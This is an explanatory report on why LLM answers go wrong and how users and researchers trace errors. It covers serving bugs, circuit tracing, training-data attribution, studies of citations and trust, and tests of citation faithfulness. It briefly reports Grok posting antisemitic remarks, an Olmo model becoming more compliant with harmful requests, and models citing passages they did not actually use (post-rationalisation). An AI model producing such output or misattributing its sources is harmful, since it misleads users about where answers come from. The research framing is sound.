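xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after this, but its next failure was no easier to explain from outside. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, first said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the blame on users. The company later attributed the behaviour to a code update on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). KEYT reports that the update was active for 16 hours and that xAI identified several instructions as the problem, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". A reader of the published prompt would not necessarily have known that a change elsewhere in the code could alter Grok's instructions.

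### Three bugs at the same time

In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, reported that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem, which traced the reports to three separate faults in the serving software:

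| Fault | Models and period |
|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the model generated tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in a *compiler*, which translates code for particular chips, affected the step that picks out the most probable next tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

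The compiler bug shows how an answer can go wrong even if the model's weights are fine. A model may give the right token the highest probability, but the serving software can still fail to choose it.

Anthropic took more than five weeks to find all the causes. The first bug began on 5 August, and the company announced that it had identified the root causes on 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Some users suspected a deliberate change. Willison (2025), a software developer who followed the incident on his blog, noted that Anthropic directly addressed such accusations. The company replied that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand.

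Users' reports helped Anthropic detect the bugs, but diagnosing a single bad answer was harder. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. Even a user who knew about the fault and had asked her question in that hour would have had no good reason to blame it, because most requests were routed correctly.

### Faults in 2026

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three separate causes, but this time all three were deliberate changes, one of which contained a bug.

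On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits had made the program look frozen. It told users about the change and let them reverse it with a command. Users could see the setting and test its effect, which made this cause unusually easy to identify. Most kept the new default anyway, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April after complaints.

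The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

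On 16 April, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. The company later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A user could not have noticed a drop that small in her own work or traced it to a sentence she had never seen.

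One expert user got unusually far. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. The symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's account. But she had thousands of detailed records, and even with these she found a change in behaviour rather than the bug itself, which took access to Anthropic's code to find.

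Companies do not always publish this much. In August 2026, Grok sent users gibberish, mainly through a web version called Grok Lite. According to the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), xAI acknowledged a temporary bug and the problem has been resolved. Users can recognize gibberish without help, but "a temporary bug" does not explain what caused it.

### Why a model answers when it doesn't know

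Specialists with access to a model's weights can sometimes see part of how it arrived at an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, replacing its hard-to-read neurons with 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas" or "a sport". They then graphed how the features had influenced one another in producing a particular answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing or boosting features in the real model and watching whether its answer changed.

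The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and the model replied that it could find no record of him. The graph suggests that declining to answer is the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever someone asks the assistant a question. For Michael Jordan, features for a known person suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers boosted the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

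The same mechanism may explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The researchers found that several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it did not have the answer. When they strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer.

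If the same thing happened with the headphones, the shop's famous name could have switched off the model's "can't answer" response even though the model had never learned the shop's sale terms. That would explain why the customer got a figure, but not why it was 30. To fix this, the developer could try training the model to separate knowing a shop's name from knowing its policies.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. To change an answer, they often needed interventions much stronger than the activity they had first observed. Boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism.

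### Matching an answer to the training text

A circuit does not show where the model learned something. For that, specialists need the training text, which most companies keep private. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the text behind its Olmo models, and anyone can search it with a tool called OLMoTrace. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how the tool looks for word-for-word matches between an answer and the 3.2 billion documents in one model's training data:

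1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs somewhere in the training text and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training text, so long stretches with rare words come first. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, it keeps 23.
3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more.
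4. It merges overlapping stretches and sorts the documents with BM25, the formula from keyword search, using the question and answer as the query.

The process takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the training text in advance. The user sees highlighted phrases in the answer and the matching documents beside it, often with a link to the original web page.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading these documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. "You have 30 days to return" probably occurs on thousands of shops' pages. The model would almost certainly have written the same words if any one of those pages had been missing from its training, so no single page counts as a cause.

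A match can also be unrelated to the error. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked an Olmo model for a short biography of himself. The biography included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted were about him. The tool found where some of the biography's stock phrases occur, but this didn't help explain the false claims.

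The true source may also fail to match the model's wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well with snippets of seven tokens. In snippets of more than 15, the new names broke up the matching text, and the tool no longer ranked the original source first. A model that restates a returns policy in its own words would cause the same problem.

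### Estimating the influence of training examples

The direct test of whether a page caused an answer is to train the model again without it. This is a removal test on the training data, but nobody can afford to repeat it for billions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text, z′ is the question with its answer, and L is the loss. ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the training text changes with each weight, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the answer. H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Broadly, a text scores highly if adjusting the weights to make it more probable also makes the answer more probable. H is far too large to compute for an LLM, so researchers use approximations.

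Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested three of these approximations on small models in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained each model twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For the facts that a model learned only from the full text, they checked whether the methods could find the removed sentences. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences linked both halves of the fact in one collection of text, and at most 26 per cent did in another, from Wikipedia. With one method, 66 per cent of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one half, for example Paris without France.

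Such sentences may still have had some influence, since a model trained on text that often mentions "Paris" may become more likely to write that word. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the methods find relevant text on average. But a list of pages that merely mention returns would give a customer little help in finding out where her 30 days came from.

Repetition makes errors harder to trace. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When one document taught each fact, an attribution method called TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it recovered less than 10 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing. BM25, a keyword-search method,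 did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

Part of the trouble comes from the mathematics of the usual training loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token in a training document, then

∇L(usual) = (1 − p) × ∇L(log-odds)

where the log-odds loss is −ln(p / (1 − p)). For a token the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds one. The words a model has learned best can therefore almost vanish from the influence score. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

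Another method, in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), adjusts copies of the model in opposite directions and compares their loss on the training text. Its results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch. These tools are improving, but a policy that thousands of shops share is still a hard case, because so many pages contain the same information that there may be no small set of documents to find.

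Tracing works better when the behaviour depends on a limited set of examples. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, investigated why an Olmo model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests. The final stage of training used pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the "better" response encouraged compliance with a harmful request, then tested changes to the data. It could do this because Ai2 had published the individual pairs, the training recipe and intermediate versions of the model.

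### What an ordinary user can open

| Source of evidence | Who can use it | What it could show about "30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Anyone, through the "Show OlmoTrace" button on Ai2's Playground website, but only for answers from Olmo models | Training documents that contain the same phrases |
| Published system prompts | Anyone, where the company publishes them, as xAI does for Grok | Instructions that may have affected the answer |
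| Incident reports | Anyone, once the company has found and announced a fault | Whether the model had a known problem that day |
| Circuit tracing | Anyone can explore the graphs that Anthropic published, but tracing a new answer from Claude requires its weights | Why the model answered at all |
| Influence estimates | Programmers with the weights and training text, using software such as *Bergson* (2026) | Training documents that may have made the answer more likely |

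OLMoTrace is the only one of these that a customer could use on her own answer within seconds. If she asked an Olmo model her question and got "30 days", the tool might show her returns pages from a dozen other shops. That would give her good reason to suspect that the figure was a common policy and to look up her own shop's terms, though it would not identify the cause. She could not conclude that those terms were missing from the training data, because OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents for each phrase and finds only exact matches.

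## Do citations help users catch and correct mistakes?

Most people who want to check an AI answer can't search its training text, but they can often open the links beside it. Suppose the shop's assistant tells the customer that she has 30 days to return the headphones and links to the "Clearance terms" page, which gives 14. To correct the mistake, she has to open the page, find the sentence about 14 days, notice that it contradicts the answer, and work out which figure applies to her. The chance that she does all of this is

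P(corrected) = P(opens) × P(finds | opens) × P(notices | finds) × P(gets the right answer | notices)

where each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If three customers in ten open the link, and 80 per cent of those still in the running succeed at each later step, only about 15 per cent end up with the right answer.

This example also favours citations, because the linked page contradicts the answer. A link to the general returns page would only have confirmed the 30-day figure.

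### How often people open a source

Most people say they check AI answers at least occasionally. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 14 said always and 39 said never. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. In a separate interview, one user said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't check it if she was in a rush.

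Browsing records show that people rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, whose Google searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to those pages and an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

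The 1 per cent is slightly rough, because Pew reran the searches a few weeks later to see what Google displayed, and recorded at most three links from each summary. Many of the visits probably needed no checking, so the figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers people miss. The gap between 8 and 15 per cent doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking, since Google showed them more often for questions and long searches, and people may click less after those anyway. Still, people clearly fail very often at the first step in the chain, which is opening a cited source. Far more people can now see these summaries, which spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026).

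People seem to check references more when researchers are watching. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 per cent for hovering over a reference and 12 per cent for clicking one. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate.

### More trust, whether or not the link is any good

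A citation can affect people who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences and showed with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations linked to Google's top results for the answer's text. For others, the citations came from earlier participants' questions, so the cited pages could be unrelated to the answer.

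Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. With adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than relevant ones did.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. Their data support this only weakly, since trust was just 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that relevant citations increase trust is much stronger.

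Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 per cent. A "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation's number, which displayed a web address, so participants may not have read the page even when they checked. When the citations were random and participants checked them, the answers had an average rating of 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

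People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, as the researchers' theory predicts, so we can't conclude that checking removes undeserved trust. Participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether losing trust in an answer helped anybody.

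Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Everyone saw the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one changed average trust by only 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

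People who were shown links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more. Li and Aral found no sign that these people noticed the broken links, even on the first question, where they spent the most time. The researchers had broken only one link in an answer, so anyone who opened a different one would have seen nothing wrong. An answer with only broken links might have caused more suspicion.

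These effects may not last once people find out whether an answer is right. Warren and colleagues had 5,151 people judge an example chatbot conversation, some with labels for its sources or its confidence. The labels slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but the effect disappeared after the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. The headphones customer learns that her answer was wrong only if the shop refuses her return.

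### Do sources help when the answer is wrong?

Researchers need to know which answers are wrong to test whether sources help people catch mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and the correct answer is no. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong.

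Some of Theta's answers included a paragraph of explanation, some had three links, and some had both or neither. All the links worked and led to relevant pages, which tended to be accurate. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct:

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
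| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone made people more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from Theta, so they helped only when Theta was right. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers.

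Even in the best case, people answered incorrectly about two-thirds of the time when Theta was wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, sources also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

Much of the problem was that people didn't open the sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and gave links, people opened at least one in 154 of 616 cases. They then answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent when they opened nothing. So only about 57 of the 616 cases, or 9 per cent, ended with both a click and a correct answer. In some of those 57 cases, people would probably have been right without clicking. The people who clicked may also have been more careful, so the links may explain only part of their higher success rate.

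People also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't.

Even among participants who opened a source after Theta gave a wrong answer, 63 per cent still got the question wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether they missed the relevant passage, misread it or preferred Theta's version. For the Brazil question, a reader might have had to find the country's population on one page and the continent's on another, then compare them. But 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it conflicted with the sources.

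People could sometimes spot a conflict without leaving the answer. Theta's wrong explanation about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half, not two-thirds. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People answered correctly 30.3 per cent of the time when they saw one of these three and 16.7 per cent when the wrong explanation was consistent. With so few, the questions may account for some of the difference. Still, two conflicting facts are probably easier to notice in one paragraph than on separate web pages.

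### Early comparisons between search and LLM answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Those who read an LLM's explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong.

The researchers then had the LLM write arguments for and against the claim. This reduced overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with search. Giving them both search results and an explanation was no better than giving them search results alone.

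*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compares conventional search with LLM-based search in a shopping task run in 2023. Ninety people had to pick the SUV in each pair that had more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine. The others used a tool that gave answers without links and was built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

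People took 3.4 minutes per choice on average with the search engine and 1.6 with the LLM. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs, at 92 and 95 per cent. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the LLM tended to get it wrong. It often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats folded down. On this pair, 93 per cent of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47 per cent of the LLM group.

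Of the 51 people in the LLM group, 30 asked a single question about the fifth pair, and 23 of those 30 accepted a wrong answer. The 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate figures and chose the right car.

The 11 people succeeded because they had split the question into smaller parts, which the LLM happened to answer correctly, not because they caught mistakes by checking. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about a particular car or measurement again. The two groups rated their tools similarly for reliability, so those who had received wrong figures apparently didn't know it.

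GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current assistants make fewer mistakes of this kind and often provide links. But the finding about how people respond still holds. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with good links, and a 2026 experiment again found that an LLM's explanations made people miss errors.

### Showing the passage instead of the whole page

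That experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), also tested a way to make checking easier. In it, 162 members of the public judged AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. For example, one article described a study that used motion-activated cameras, but the wrong answer referred to drones instead.

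One group could open the full article, and a second could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a keyword-search formula. A third could open an LLM's explanation of whether the answer was right.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
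| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers that people caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The estimates in the last row follow from the two rows above it. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *c* the share of wrong answers that they caught. If 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, then

correct = 0.7a + 0.3c

accepted = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

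Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

c = 0.5 + (correct − accepted) / 0.6

For the LLM explanations, this is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.40.

Irons and colleagues found that people with LLM explanations were significantly worse at judging the wrong answers than either of the other groups. The LLM explanation group's overall accuracy was still high, mainly because most of the answers were right and people accepted nearly all of them. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, so a designer who looked only at that row might choose the LLM explanations because they were fastest.

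People did much better with the three paragraphs. They took 28 per cent less time than with the full article and caught about as many errors, but they also rejected more right answers (about 16 per cent by the same arithmetic, compared with 9 per cent). The researchers suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. This would be a particular problem for answers that draw on several parts of a document. For lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the paragraphs than with the full article, although this difference could be due to chance.

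The results are weak evidence about whether users would open the sources on their own, because the participants' only task was to check answers and the researchers excluded those who rarely opened the material. An assistant that displayed the passage automatically would remove the need to click, but people might still not read it. A link that jumps to the right sentence would also save some searching, but the experiment didn't test one.

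An exact quotation would help the headphones customer a lot if it came from the right page. She would see "You may return these items within 14 days" next to the assistant's "You have 30 days", and would almost certainly notice the conflict. If the assistant quoted the general returns page instead, the quotation would make the wrong answer look even better supported.

People can also become more doubtful without acting on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an LLM's answer about scholarly papers to the evidence for it. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a simpler one. With the evidence links, their trust in the LLM fell by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate amount, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several edited the answers very little, which the researchers think may have been partly due to time pressure.

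### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Software can also point out which part of an answer to check. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in a second SUV experiment, with 120 people and GPT-3, an older model that provided a probability for each piece of text it generated. One version of the tool coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. Another also coloured the other numbers green, and a third used no colours.

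For the pair of cars that the LLM tended to get wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53 per cent with red highlighting only and 58 per cent with red and green. The highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. With highlighting, 31 people began this task by asking for a full comparison of the two cars, and 15 of them then asked another useful question. Almost nobody asked such a follow-up question without highlighting.

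However, the researchers had made this unusually easy. They had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. They had also chosen a case where the model gave its mistakes low probabilities. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong figure a high probability and repeat the mistake when the user asks again. The experiment shows that people will follow up a good warning, but a real assistant's warnings will often be worse.

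Highlighting may do little good if people can't follow it up. Li and Aral tested a version of their AI search answers that marked claims that conflicted with other sources in orange and supported claims in green. Trust fell by 0.16 points, and it was lower still when people saw only the orange. But people spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw no colours. These answers had no links to open. Li and Aral measured trust and not accuracy, so people may have become more suspicious of good answers as well as bad ones.

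### Rejecting a wrong answer or finding its cause

None of these experiments asked people to explain why an answer was wrong. Ding and colleagues measured trust, as did Li and Aral. Irons and colleagues measured detection by asking participants only to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Kim and colleagues and Spatharioti and colleagues also measured whether people ended up with the right answer, which is a form of repair.

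Correcting a wrong answer was easier in those two experiments than it usually is, because each question had only two possible answers. Anyone who rejected Theta's "yes" about Brazil had the right answer, "no", without looking anything up. The headphones customer could reject 30 days and still not know that the correct period is 14. She would need a page that gives the correct period, so a good source would help her more than a warning that the answer might be wrong.

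Highlighting comes closer to localisation, because a number marked in red shows where the mistake may be. But an SUV buyer who saw the red number, asked again and got the correct number would still not know that the LLM had first given the cargo space with the seats up.

In two of the experiments, participants could not have found the true cause of the wrong answers from the sources, because the cause was the researchers' instructions to the model, which participants never saw. Irons and colleagues instructed an LLM to be "plausible but incorrect", and Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct.

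Kim and colleagues had also interviewed 16 people while they used ChatGPT, and one of them took a citation to imply that the information "came from this source". That would have been false for every link in the later experiment, because ChatGPT wrote Theta's answers and the researchers added links from a different product, Perplexity. The links still helped people reject wrong answers.

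## Does a citation show what the answer was based on?

A link to the shop's returns page beside "30 days" doesn't prove that the assistant got the figure from that page, though a customer will probably assume it did. The link may be dead, or the page may not give the figure. The page may also give 30 days without having influenced the answer. A customer is least likely to notice this last problem, because everything she can check looks right.

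### Real, supporting and used

A citation must at least point to a source that exists. An assistant might link to a "Sale returns FAQ" that the shop never published. The customer would discover this as soon as she clicked. Real pages also disappear. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.1 to 15.5 per cent of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer opened. One pointed to a US government climate report on a website that had shut down months earlier.

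Some models also open web addresses produced from their training, without finding them through a search. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, reports that 26.7 per cent of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches. Addresses produced from training failed more often than those from search results, because some were made up and some sites blocked automated visitors.

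Even when a cited page exists, it may not support the claim. For example, an assistant might say that a shop accepts returns within 30 days and link to the shop's delivery page, which has no information about returns.

Even if the cited page supports the answer, as the general returns page does, the model may not have used it. The model could have written "30 days" from its training and added the link because the page agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that most earlier work tested only whether the cited document supports the statement. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

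### How a model can cite a page it didn't use

Links that a separate program adds after the model has finished cannot show where the answer came from. If the model writes the citations along with the answer, the cited pages may have influenced the answer.

Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to show why a reader can't tell whether an answer was based on the document it cites. The model receives a document that names Berlin as the capital, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that agreed, which the researchers call *post-rationalisation*. The reader sees the same answer and the same citation either way.

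Experiments on one model suggest that answering and citing can be partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the same questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to add a citation. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, an important signal was that "Uganda" also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals, although the researchers had expected it to be. The study used very simple questions and did not trace the whole citation pathway. Still, a model that cites documents largely because they mention the name in the question could easily cite one it did not use.

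A citation can mislead someone looking for the cause of an error. Suppose a shop's assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return sale items and cites the general returns page. The shop adds a line to that page saying the limit for sale items is 14 days. If the model took the figure from the page, the answer will probably change. If the figure came from training and the model only linked to the page, the answer may stay at 30 days, and the shop will still not know why.

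### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, where it had no factual context, and ran the question again. A model that cites passages for their content should not cite the altered one.

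When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases if that passage was a random one. It did so in 57 per cent of cases if it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and in 55 per cent if it had already cited the passage for something else.

According to the paper's summary, up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful. But the experiment measured how often a citation followed a planted phrase, not what share of everyday citations are unfaithful.

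Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a comparison that the original lacked and found a further problem. A model that has already cited a passage for something else may well cite it again, even if nobody plants anything there. After the planting, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but it had cited all of them before the planting too. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence with the planted phrase, the rate was 11 to 20 per cent. The original figure of 55 per cent is therefore hard to interpret.

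Their main test used passages that the model had received but not cited. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Command R+, followed the planted phrase for 14.0 per cent of claims on the questions Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9 per cent on web text. Other groups had built three search agents by training the same model to give correct answers. These agents did no better, probably because their training did not reward accurate citations.

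In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although it still had the article on Ledger.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions. The prompt told it to answer from the passages, and the cartoon summary now contained the words. A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the original was unfaithful, since the model may have got Ledger's name from the article on him. But the test does show that citations depend partly on matching words, which makes them weak evidence of where an answer came from.

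### Changing the fact in the passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact in the passages, typically a date, with a false one and repeated the question. If the model gave the false fact, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, which the passages no longer contained, it had relied on its training.

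Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims the researchers could classify came from training. Within one family of models, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, probably because larger models remember more facts. The rate also depended on how far the new date was from the true one. When the new date was off by two to five years instead of 18 to 40, the rate fell from 8.2 to 4.6 per cent in one model and from 13.3 to 8.5 per cent in another.

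The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims that came from training, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't have used the presence of a citation to tell which claims came from the passages. The reader could have caught the mismatch by opening the cited passage, but only because the researchers had changed the date in it. In ordinary use, the passage would usually agree with what the model learned in training, so a reader who checked it would find no mismatch.

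In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in that family gave both the date from the passage and the one learned in training, with an objection that the source seemed wrong. This was more helpful because a user would know that the dates conflicted and where each came from.

### Removing passages and rerunning the model

The removal test can also identify which passages produced an answer. In the simplest version, called *leave-one-out*, a developer deletes one passage at a time, reruns the model and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes.

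Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes random combinations of passages or sentences instead. Each one has an even chance of staying in on each run. For each combination v, ContextCite calculates f(v), the probability that the model would write the original answer, and then fits a linear formula:

ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

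There are d passages, and vᵢ is 1 if passage i stays in and 0 if it does not. The score wᵢ estimates how much that passage contributed to the answer, and b is the baseline with every passage removed. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which is easier to fit than a probability because it can take any value. ContextCite chooses b and the scores to minimise

Σ (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

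where the first sum covers all the runs. The λ term pushes the scores of unimportant passages to zero, so that the method needs fewer runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it needed only 32 runs to score 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

Suppose the shop's LLM receives the general returns page, a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) and a page about delivery, and it answers "30 days". Only the returns page gives that figure. The model has a 90 per cent chance of giving the same answer with this page and a 10 per cent chance without it. Leave-one-out finds the cause immediately. ContextCite also finds it, with a score of 4.39 for the returns page and zero for the others. (For simplicity, this uses all eight combinations of pages and ignores the λ term.)

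Now suppose the FAQ gives 30 days too. Removing either page alone changes nothing, because the model can still read the figure on the other, so leave-one-out finds no cause. The chance of "30 days" falls only when both pages are removed. The delivery page never makes a difference, so the table omits it.

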